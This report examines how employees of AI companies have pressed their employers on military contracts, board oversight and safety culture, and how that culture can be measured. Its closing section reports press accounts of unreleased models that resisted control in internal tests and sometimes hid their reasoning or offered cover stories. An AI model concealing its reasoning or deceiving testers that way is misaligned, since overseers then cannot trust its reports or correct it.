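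| Google letter, April 2026 | Don't sign a classified Pentagon deal | About 600 employees, later perhaps 1,000 | Signed the deal and defended it | No known change to the deal |
| Google DeepMind union bid, from May 2026 | Recognise two unions and limit military work | Union members, on behalf of about 1,200 staff | Refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks | Staff ballot due as of 1 December |

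### Project Maven

Bloomberg reported that the Maven petition had more than 4,000 signers, while an anonymous source quoted by The Express Tribune put the number at more than 6,400. The petition was open for months, so the counts may come from different dates. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that the petition asked Google to cancel the contract and to write, publish and enforce a clear policy on such work.

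In June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The organisers celebrated in an email to the signers, but warned that "we must ensure that we are not cut out of the process" of governing Google's forthcoming AI principles. This was a good warning, because Google could change the principles without anyone's agreement. They included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, which Google withdrew in February 2025.

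The campaign's success may also have made later campaigns harder to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google afterwards cracked down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network.

### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it and had hindered its oversight. Within days, nearly all the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, so they would have risked little by leaving. Their departure would have left OpenAI with hardly any employees.

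OpenAI's board was meant to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, and its strongest power was dismissing the chief executive. The staff letter showed that the board could not use this power without employees' support. Employees had used the same leverage to stop a military contract at Google, but at OpenAI it protected an executive from the people responsible for overseeing him.

It is less clear that the staff overturned a safety decision. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be right, because directors need to be able to trust what the chief executive tells them in order to judge whether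 the company's products are safe.

Employees had personal reasons to want Altman back. His dismissal endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and once most people had signed the open letter, refusing would have been conspicuous. But many probably believed that the board was acting recklessly, and it had given them almost no evidence to the contrary. Employees had great power over a decision they had very little chance to scrutinise. A board that may one day have to overrule a popular chief executive should work out beforehand what it could tell the staff.

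### Military contracts in 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal after news of it leaked, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). In early May a Google DeepMind researcher estimated that about 1,000 had signed. That was a quarter of the 4,000 who signed in 2018, when Google's parent company had roughly half as many employees.

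Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Refusing would have been much riskier for the company than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered all defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court, but other companies could see what might happen to them if they refused.

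Many Google employees also didn't know about the contract. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company never clearly informed staff that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it. People can't sign a letter about a decision they haven't heard of, so secrecy weakens collective action as well as individual scrutiny.

The contract affected safety governance as well as military ethics. It states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said this did not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. If so, a customer could have a filter removed even if safety staff had decided that the model needed it.

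OpenAI conceded more over its own Pentagon deal. It had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before signing. The deal led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

Earlier in the dispute, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter asking their companies to keep to Anthropic's limits. The tactic was sensible because a company that refuses alone can expect a rival to take the contract, but it loses less if its rivals refuse too. Both companies signed contracts despite the letter.

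### A union at Google DeepMind

About a week after Google's deal, DeepMind employees in London asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98% of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid. Other staff did not take part, so the figure doesn't show what they wanted.

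The employees wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. On 19 May management refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). This opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee for compulsory recognition if the talks failed.

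By 1 December a ballot was approaching. Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that the union would win the right to negotiate for 1,200 employees if more people voted yes than no. If half of them voted, 301 yes votes would be enough, a quarter of the staff. Organisers hoped for a turnout above 50%, presumably in part because management could easily dismiss a union with such a small mandate.

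Winning recognition might not give staff a say over military work. Google DeepMind described the request it had declined as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reported that management now argued staff could not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they worked on. Management seems to be right about the legal minimum, because compulsory recognition in Britain normally covers only pay, hours and holiday unless both sides agree to more. A recognised union could still keep raising the subject at regular meetings with management, whereas an open letter is easy to ignore after a few weeks. But the union would have no automatic right to see a risk report or discuss a model's release, and no veto like the one German works councils have over monitoring technology.

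The CWU's campaign may also include "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on products such as Gemini. British law protects strikes about employees' own working conditions much better than strikes about an employer's choice of customers. The demand for a right to refuse projects may therefore be easier to strike over than the demand to end a contract.

A right to refuse has a drawback as a safety measure. If five people on a team of 50 refuse to work on a project, the other 45 can finish it, and the five most worried people no longer see what is happening. Refusing lets them follow their consciences, which is worth something, but it won't change the project unless many people refuse or those who do are hard to replace. The ethics body could do more if it had access to evidence and could delay a decision. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might seek a seat in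 ethics or deployment reviews, or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Google has become somewhat more open to unions, though the law left it little choice. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported that in November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. OpenAI has no recognised union. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were coming to support organising, partly because they worried about corporate governance that would centralise power. This account is second-hand, and Steinhorn's article relies mainly on union supporters.

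### Did the pressure cause the results?

The protests probably influenced Google's decision on Maven. They had gone on for months, and Google gave up the contract even though executives had hoped it would lead to much larger ones. But Bloomberg reported that Google was already unlikely to win the Pentagon's biggest cloud contracts, because it had less experience than its rivals with the systems large agencies use. Google may therefore have lost less business by giving up Maven than those hopes suggest. Academics were also campaigning against the project and the press was covering it closely, so nobody outside Google's leadership can separate the petition's effect from the effects of the campaign and the coverage.

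Comparing Maven with the 2026 letter doesn't solve the problem, because too much had changed. The later letter had fewer signers, but Google also had more to lose by refusing, its rivals had already agreed, and layoffs had made tech workers less secure. Any of these might explain why it failed. At OpenAI, customers were boycotting ChatGPT while staff were objecting to the Pentagon deal, and in 2023 investors as well as employees wanted Altman back.

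This comparison also covers only disputes that reached the newspapers. It leaves out most failed petitions, as well as projects that executives quietly dropped because they expected their engineers to object. The cases show that employees sometimes get what they ask for, but not how often this happens or how many signatures it takes.

Most of the campaigns were about military work, and may have attracted unusually strong support for that reason. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, AI researchers working in the US rated their trust in the American military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73 out of 3, while the American public rated theirs at 1.56. A letter against releasing a model with weak safeguards might draw far fewer signatures, because employees disagree more about the risk. The gap between researchers and the public is also a reason not to treat the view of most staff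 as the view of the public.

### Coxon, Robinson and Liguori

Employees give up more by resigning than by signing a letter, so a resignation can be more persuasive. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and gave up his equity. On 8 September he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show whether he was right. Four months is a short time to judge how a company makes decisions, but long enough to learn what colleagues think. Two current employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with his account of what AI developers believe.

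*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. Their proposals ranged from a new committee to a ban on superintelligence. Congressional leaders showed little urgency, however, and one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The House had only four more days in session before the November election.

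New York's city council moved faster, and its speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it might subpoena them. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for violations that the whistleblowers report. This could make up for some lost equity, but only when a company has broken a rule, so a person who resigned to give a general warning like Coxon's would get nothing.

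David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety staff after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture "broken". According to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), he argued that safety controls failed repeatedly across the industry and that AI companies should adopt standards as strict as those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it did not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it had paused training its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

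OpenAI's reply doesn't refute Robinson, because a company can pause when it notices a danger and still have a culture in which its controls keep failing. But the pause is evidence that OpenAI's leaders sometimes put safety ahead of speed. OpenAI had also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model did not meet its safety standards. There is no evidence that Robinson's essay influenced either decision.

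Sofia Liguori's resignation from Google DeepMind drew less attention than Coxon's but had a more specific result. She left because she thought the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated killing. She also published an employment agreement that barred researchers for life from criticising DeepMind. Steinhorn reported that the company was looking to amend these clauses for existing staff. Liguori had identified specific wording that DeepMind could change, whereas Anthropic could not have fixed what Coxon described by editing a contract.

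When a critic with Robinson's experience leaves, the company may lose knowledge of which controls failed before and which promised repairs never happened. Colleagues lose someone who was willing to ask awkward questions. Resignations also make it harder for the company to judge staff opinion. If 20 people on a safety team of 100 oppose a release and ten of them resign, opposition on the team falls from 20% to 11%. An executive could mistake this drop for growing confidence in the release, although nobody has changed their mind.

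A company that is losing many people could lose much of its internal criticism. *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* (Nolan, August 2026) described low morale and a "talent exodus" at DeepMind, although people leave for many reasons besides safety. A company could recover some of the lost criticism by letting every departing safety employee meet a board member without executives present, so that the board hears their concerns before the press reports them.

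### What happens when AI does more of the work

Employees' leverage depends on being hard to replace, and frontier AI companies are trying to build systems that can do their jobs. Several current and former Google employees told Nolan that this was already reducing their leverage. The DeepMind researcher said that as automation reduced staff numbers across the industry, it was getting harder to organise the kind of resistance that ended Google's role in Maven. Layoffs and cost-cutting have the same effect, so it is hard to know how much of the change is due to AI.

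The best reply is that automation can make the remaining people more powerful for a time. If 1,000 researchers do ten kinds of work in equal numbers and AI takes over nine, the company keeps 100 people for the tenth. If those 100 walk out, all ten kinds of work eventually stop. Before automation, 100 people could have stopped everything only if they all did the same essential job. A group of 100 is also easier to organise than a group of 1,000. Liguori made a similar point to Steinhorn, arguing that systems like Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that companies "cannot afford strikes". She added that she was not claiming a strike was close.

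Employees' leverage might rise for several years and then collapse within months, and they might not recognise the peak until it had passed. Once AI can do the tenth kind of work well enough to keep things running until the company can hire replacements, the company can let the last 100 people go, even if AI can't match them. Those 100 are also likely to be senior people with a lot of equity, chosen by the executives they would have to oppose.

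A company with fewer employees also has fewer people who could expose a dangerous decision. Suppose each person who knows about the decision has a 2% chance of telling someone outside the company. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one speaks is 98%. With 20 it is 33%, and with five it is about 10%. People influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but a secret would still be much safer with five people than with 200.

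AI agents can leave detailed records of what they do, and a complete log may be better evidence than an engineer's memory. An outside evaluator with access like that of METR's staff at Anthropic could read such logs even if few employees were left to interview. But the company owns the logs and decides who may see them, and it can delete logs but not an engineer's memory.

DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable. This is a good argument, because a right that staff win while they are hard to replace may last after that changes, depending on the form it takes. Google unilaterally withdrew its weapons pledge after less than seven years. By contrast, if the Central Arbitration Committee orders Google to recognise a union, British law would generally prevent the company from applying to end that recognition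 for three years.

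## How safety culture and employee trust are measured

Staff make their views plain when they sign a letter, resign or vote for a union, but usually only after a dispute has begun. A company or an outsider can notice trouble earlier by surveying staff, interviewing them, counting the concerns they report, scoring written policies or sending in inspectors. Surveys mainly measure trust. Judging whether a company deserves that trust requires someone who can compare what staff say with what the company has done.

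### The signs that the EU and the Future of Life Institute look for

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commits companies to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Measure 8.3 gives seven examples of signs that a company has one. The right-hand column below suggests evidence that could confirm each sign.

| Sign in Measure 8.3 | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff | A short test of what staff know about the framework |
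| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about serious risks | Objections on file, with the replies |
| People who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking | Rules on pay and promotion, and interviews |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The survey, with its response rate |
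| Staff use the internal channels, and the company acts appropriately on reports | Report statistics and case files |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy and the reminders |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe | What happened to the careers of people who reported |

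The list joins its signs with "and/or", so a company may need only one, and none has a minimum standard. A company could still cite its annual reminder about the whistleblower policy even if its survey found that only 40% of staff were comfortable raising concerns.

The Code is also voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes Measure 8.3, and Meta declined. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so it could presumably now ask a signatory for the results of any survey it has run.

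The Future of Life Institute's best-practice note calls for at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and for no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The Institute doesn't explain why it chose 70%. For each of the nine companies in its July 2026 index, it listed any dismissals, lawsuits and leaks that it knew of, but it cited no staff surveys. It acknowledges that its methods may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

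A company could pass the 70% test even if the employees whose concerns matter most are afraid to raise them. For example, if 100 of its 1,000 employees work on safety and only those 100 are afraid to raise concerns, the company scores 90%.

The Institute also treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, reasoning that the company must be solving problems internally, but the number can also be low because employees are frightened. The Institute's lists of incidents have a similar weakness, because they depend heavily on press coverage. It found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, none of which has published a whistleblower policy.

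### What a survey misses when people don't answer

Suppose a company invites all 1,000 of its staff to take an anonymous survey and 300 answer. Of these, 240 people, or 80%, agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The company still can't tell whether it has met a 70% benchmark for its whole staff, because it doesn't know what the other 700 think. The share of all staff who agree could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 700 agree, to 94%, if they all do. To reach 70%, 460 of them would have to agree.

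Neither extreme is likely, but people who don't answer may well differ from those who do. An employee who expects punishment for speaking up has reason to distrust a survey that her employer calls anonymous, and one who thinks nothing will change has little reason to fill it in. If many such people stay away, the result will look too good. But angry employees may be keener than others to answer, which would make it look too bad.

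The usual margin of error doesn't account for any of this. It would be about four percentage points either way if the 300 people had been drawn at random, but they chose whether to take part.

A high response rate solves most of the problem. If 900 people answered and 80% agreed, the true share would lie between 72% and 82%, and the company would pass whatever the other 100 thought. A company that can't persuade 900 people to answer could draw 150 names at random and work hard to reach them. If 135 answered and 80% of them agreed, the company-wide share would probably lie between about 65% and 88%, allowing for both the 15 who didn't answer and chance in the random selection. That range is much narrower than the one from the 300 volunteers, with fewer than half as many answers.

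The wording "without fear" leaves out the other main reason employees stay silent, which is the belief that speaking up changes nothing. A company would score 100% if all its staff felt safe speaking up, even if they also thought that nobody listened.

Asking executives is no substitute for asking staff, because executives mostly hear from the people who speak up and are badly placed to judge how many don't. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI. In it, 90% of the executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns about the technology.

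### The survey by AIWI and Coventry University

Staff may be more willing to answer an outside organisation. AIWI developed a survey with Coventry University, open to any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI. The core part takes about five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. It covers the concerns that staff could raise, what stops them from doing so, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for raising them. Employees can also book an interview.

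Every question is optional, including the one about where respondents work. AIWI advises them to use a personal device and a private network. It says it doesn't track IP addresses and that it stores any contact details separately from the answers. Coventry's ethics board approved the questions.

Anonymity makes it hard to know whether a respondent really works at an AI company, so AIWI uses four checks:

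- The route by which someone reached the survey gives a first indication of who they are.
- Some questions ask about trivial details that only an insider should know.
- AIWI looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey.
- After the survey closes, it removes responses that contradict themselves in ways that suggest bad faith.

These checks are sensible, but a former employee could pass them, and so might a current employee who answers twice. A few false responses can matter in a small survey. If 200 real employees answer and 40 of them fear retaliation, 20 impostors who all claim to fear it would raise the share from 20% to 27%.

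Some of the checks also seem to conflict with the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The first statement may mean that AIWI collects nothing that could identify anyone. Employees worried about being identified would want AIWI to explain the difference.

Recruitment is the bigger limitation. AIWI mentions "specific recruitment strategies" without describing them, perhaps because a description would help impostors. It has no list of all the staff at the six companies, so it can't draw a random sample. People with a grievance are probably more likely to hear about a whistleblower support group's survey and to answer it. Companies may also resist such projects. According to Transformer, AIWI received its cease-and-desist letter after a campaign asking a company's employees whether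 they supported internal whistleblower channels.

The survey could therefore show what kinds of obstacles employees face, but it will be much weaker evidence of how common they are. AIWI doesn't plan to rank companies, which is wise with a sample like this. It promises a report on its survey page but gives no results there.

### What interviews add

An employee who ticks "disagree" on a survey may be afraid of her manager, of looking foolish or of losing her work visa, and an interviewer can find out which. The best questions are about events, such as when she last had a doubt about a safety decision, whom she told and what happened next. Her answers may be wrong or incomplete, but an interviewer with access to the company's records can check them, which isn't possible when the question is how safe she feels.

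Interviews are a good way to discover problems but a poor way to estimate how common they are. Suppose 10% of staff have seen a manager hide a test result. Interviews with 20 randomly chosen employees would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. But if two of the 20 described such a case, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

Whom researchers interview also affects the findings. Interviews with current employees leave out everyone who quit in frustration, while former employees may be unusually critical or may not know that the company has since fixed the problems they saw. A good study includes both groups and reports their answers separately.

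An interviewer who already believes that a company is reckless is likely to interpret employees' answers as support for that belief. To reduce this bias, two people can classify the answers independently and then compare their results. The interviewers should also come from outside the company, since few employees will tell the human resources department that they don't trust it.

### Eight reports, and two explanations

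Companies can easily count the concerns that staff report, but the number is hard to interpret. *Listen up/speak up*, from New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, warns that few disclosures might mean either that there are few problems or that staff don't trust the system.

| | Problems staff noticed | Share reported | Reports | Problems nobody reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
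| Company B | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 |

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If Company B wins its employees' trust and the share they report doubles to 40%, it will receive 16 reports instead of 8. An executive who sees only the total may conclude that safety has got worse.

An inspection can help tell the two companies apart. Suppose inspectors at Company B search for problems without looking at the reports, and find ten that staff had noticed. If staff had reported two of the ten, the reporting rate is about 20%, and the eight reports probably came from about 40 problems. At Company A, the inspectors might find five problems, of which staff had reported four, a rate of about 80%. These estimates are rough because the numbers are small, and they will be too optimistic if employees hide the same problems from both the inspectors and the company.

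In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether heavy use of an internal reporting system is a bad sign for a company. They analysed more than a million reports by employees of publicly traded US companies, using data from NAVEX, the service that Anthropic now uses for anonymous reports. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

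The study can't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because good managers may both encourage reports and avoid legal trouble. It also covered all workplace complaints, and a company with few lawsuits could still have a dangerous model. Still, it is good evidence against assuming that a company is healthy because few people use its reporting channel, and it supports Measure 8.3's choice of active use as a sign of health.

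Companies can also track what happens to each report. Mondaq's *The signals of a healthy speak up culture* recommends monitoring how long cases take, how many are substantiated and what comes of them. All three measures need careful interpretation in AI safety. A case may close quickly because somebody dismissed it without reading the evidence. If investigators substantiate 95% of reports, staff may be waiting for proof before they speak up, which could be too late for a dangerous model. An objection to a lawful release may be right even though it alleges no broken rule for investigators to substantiate. It would be more useful to know how many reports led to changes and how many people who reported a concern would do so again.

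### Scoring a culture from its documents

Outsiders who can't survey staff or see reports often score what companies have published. Campos and colleagues' *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines a speak-up culture as one in which employees feel comfortable raising concerns without fear of the consequences. It stresses that people several levels below senior management create and observe risks. Stelling and colleagues drew their scoring criteria from this work but scored only the text of companies' safety frameworks, which can't show how comfortable employees feel raising concerns.

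Each framework received a score between 0% and 100% for speak-up culture. A score of 10% means the framework barely mentions the subject, and 90% means it covers the subject excellently and in detail. One researcher scored all the governance criteria, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

| Company | Speak-up score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation and limits on non-disparagement clauses |
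| G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates | 90% | Anonymous reports and a promise to address them promptly |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Whistleblower protection, including for some reports to government agencies |
| OpenAI | 25% | A reference to its whistleblower policy, but no promise against retaliation |

OpenAI's score is low because its ban on retaliation is in a separate Raising Concerns Policy, and Stelling and colleagues didn't count other documents. xAI's high score is harder to defend. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI answered that its policy did not provide for anonymous reporting and that management had to approve any investigation. On paper, an engineer with a complaint about her managers would be better off at OpenAI than at xAI, even though xAI scored higher.

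There are two smaller reasons for caution about the scores. Stelling and her co-authors did the scoring at SaferAI, and they disclose that this nonprofit helped write G42's framework. They also report that eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower, but the table shows five scores above 10%, which leaves only seven companies.

Other document reviews have similar problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared companies' frameworks with Measure 8.3 and found no internal reporting or anti-retaliation mechanism in Google's or Meta's framework, although both companies describe such mechanisms in their codes of conduct. Scores can also rise just because a company discloses more, which partly explains why Google's average score for its whistleblowing policy rose from 1.54 out of 10 in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025)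 to 5.6 a year later.

Document scoring is still worth doing because it is inexpensive and outsiders can repeat it without permission. Stelling and colleagues also published the quotations and reasons behind every score, so a company can dispute how it was scored. Scoring is most informative when it finds that a commitment is missing, because employees can't hold a company to a promise it never made. A high score is much weaker evidence, because a company can write an excellent policy and ignore it.

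### The expert panel on Boeing

Inspectors with enough access can compare a company's documents with what its employees know and do. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress then required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to appoint an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and how the company used powers the FAA had delegated to it. The panel's 24 members included people from NASA, airlines and labour unions.

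Over about a year, the panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews, and met employees at six company locations. Its February 2024 report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had several reporting systems, but employees were confused about which to use and when, and some doubted the systems would protect them from retaliation.

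The panel also examined the engineers Boeing employs to check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference. The panel agreed that this was an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about salaries and temporary layoffs. Someone scoring Boeing's documents would probably have given it credit for the reporting systems and the reorganisation without discovering either problem.

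Inspections like this are slow. In January 2024, a few weeks before the expert panel reported, the cover over an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The experts had no mandate to investigate particular accidents, but they wrote that recent quality problems had added to their concerns. They also gave Boeing no overall score, which avoids false precision but makes it harder for a later panel to judge whether the culture has improved.

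In November 2016, almost two years before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing surveyed its engineers who did checks for the FAA. A congressional investigation found that 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Up to 71% were therefore not concerned, so Boeing might have passed the Future of Life Institute's 70% benchmark. The questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company should investigate when nearly a third of its safety staff are worried about reporting pressure, even if it has met a target.

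Congress ordered the panel's review, so Boeing could not decide whether it took place. Evaluators at AI companies mostly lack this advantage. METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, depended on OpenAI's invitation and on a scope OpenAI had agreed to. An inspection of safety culture on those terms could easily miss what staff most wanted to discuss.

### A measurement plan for a company of 1,000

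These methods fail in different ways, so a company should use several and investigate when their results differ. NHS England's *NHS freedom to speak up guide* (2022) similarly advises leaders in the English health service to "triangulate data" to identify wider problems.

The board's safety committee, not the executives, should choose an outside organisation, such as a university, to run the surveys. The committee and the organisation should agree on the questions and the publication date before the first survey, so that nobody can quietly drop a bad result.

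Suppose that 100 of the company's 1,000 employees test models, build safeguards or write risk reports. Twice a year, the outside organisation would survey all 100 of them and 150 others drawn at random, and report the two groups separately. The survey could take ten minutes and ask:

- Can you raise safety concerns without fear?
- If you raised one, would somebody who could change the decision take it seriously?
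- In the past six months, did you notice a safety problem that someone ought to report? Did you report it, and if not, why not?
- Who makes the final decision to release a model, and where would you take an objection if nobody had broken a rule?

The last question has a right answer, so it is a better test of whether staff understand the framework than asking them if they do. The third gives a rough estimate of the reporting rate, which the company needs to interpret its report statistics. If 50 people noticed a problem and only ten reported it, the company looks more like Company B than Company A, although some of the 50 may have noticed the same problem.

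The outside organisation would keep its list of who has answered separate from the answers, so that it could send reminders without knowing what anyone wrote. It should never give the company results for fewer than ten people, or results that would let someone work out a smaller group's answers by subtraction. For example, if it released results for a department of 40 and for the 35 members who are not managers, anyone could work out what the five managers had answered.

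| Evidence | When | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Twice a year, and after events such as the dismissal of a safety researcher | Safety staff are over ten points less confident than others, or trust doesn't move after a major change |
| Thirty interviews, half with people who have raised a concern | Once a year | People who used a channel would not use it again |
| Report statistics | Every quarter | Reports fall while more staff notice problems |
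| Careers of people who reported by name | A year after each case | They get smaller pay rises, or leave more often, than similar colleagues |
| Ten safety decisions chosen by the inspectors | Once a year | An objection never reached the decision-maker or never got an answer |

The two regular surveys and thirty 45-minute interviews would take about 106 hours of employees' time a year, less than three working weeks for one person. Hiring the outside organisation would cost more, and so would the inspection, because the inspectors would need clearance to read sensitive files. A company that spends heavily on training models should be able to afford both.

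Some results will remain weak. The company can't follow the careers of people who reported anonymously, and in most years there may be too few named reporters to tell retaliation from bad luck. The first survey will provide only a baseline.

The company should publish the survey results with the exact questions, the number of people invited, the number who answered, and the range of possible results depending on how the others would have answered. Having to publish a range as wide as "between 24% and 94%" would give the company a strong reason to improve its response rate. The company should not tie managers' bonuses to the score, because some managers would then press their teams to give favourable answers.

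A company that will pay for only one part of the plan should choose the review of the ten decisions. Inspectors can trace an objection from the person who wrote it to the person who made the decision, and see whether anyone replied. This check relies mainly on existing records, so it depends less on frightened employees, who may avoid a survey or give polite answers in an interview.

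## What employees of AI companies say about their employers' governance

No frontier AI company appears to have published a staff survey that could show how widely employees trust its safety decisions. The direct evidence comes from a campaign group's interviews, anonymous sources in the press, posts by individual researchers and some older academic studies. These sources can show that some employees hold a view, but they are much less reliable for estimating how many do.

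### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders of frontier AI companies, including contractors, and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's speak-up channel. Employees also distrusted the process, suspecting that a report would achieve nothing, or even that reporting was a trap that could make their working lives harder. One insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected that using an official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

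A company will struggle to dispel a fear of subtle consequences. If a manager gives an engineer duller projects in the months after she reports a concern, she may never know whether he is punishing her, and retaliation would be harder to prove than if he had dismissed her. The insider's prediction helps explain why someone would stay silent, but it isn't evidence that the company has punished anyone.

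AIWI doesn't disclose how many people it interviewed, how it found them, which companies they worked for or how many had already left. The number matters because if six out of ten randomly chosen insiders didn't understand their channel, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, whereas with 60 out of 100 it would be between about 50% and 70%. The sample probably wasn't random, since AIWI's interviews, like its survey, are likely to attract people with a grievance. The origin of the two comments is also unclear, as AIWI's campaign page attributes them to an anonymous survey, while the *Call* presents them as things insiders said in conversation.

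AIWI released these findings in 2025 as part of its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and reported that every insider it had spoken to supported publication. It may have spoken mainly to people who already sympathised, though the proposal is also easy to agree with. But AIWI also wrote that conversations with staff had left it with an "okay" impression of the whistleblowing system at at least one company, which it did not name. This is more believable because admitting it does little to help the campaign.

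Some of the findings may be out of date, because OpenAI has revised its policy and Anthropic has published one on breaches of its scaling policy. AIWI's newer survey of staff at six companies might show whether employees now understand their channels better, but AIWI has not yet published the report it promised.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of the AI workers surveyed had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so an engineer who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count the same as one who kept quiet about a dangerous test result. "AI workers" is also a much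 broader group than the staff of frontier AI companies. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how those companies make safety decisions.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a cover story. One researcher thought that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

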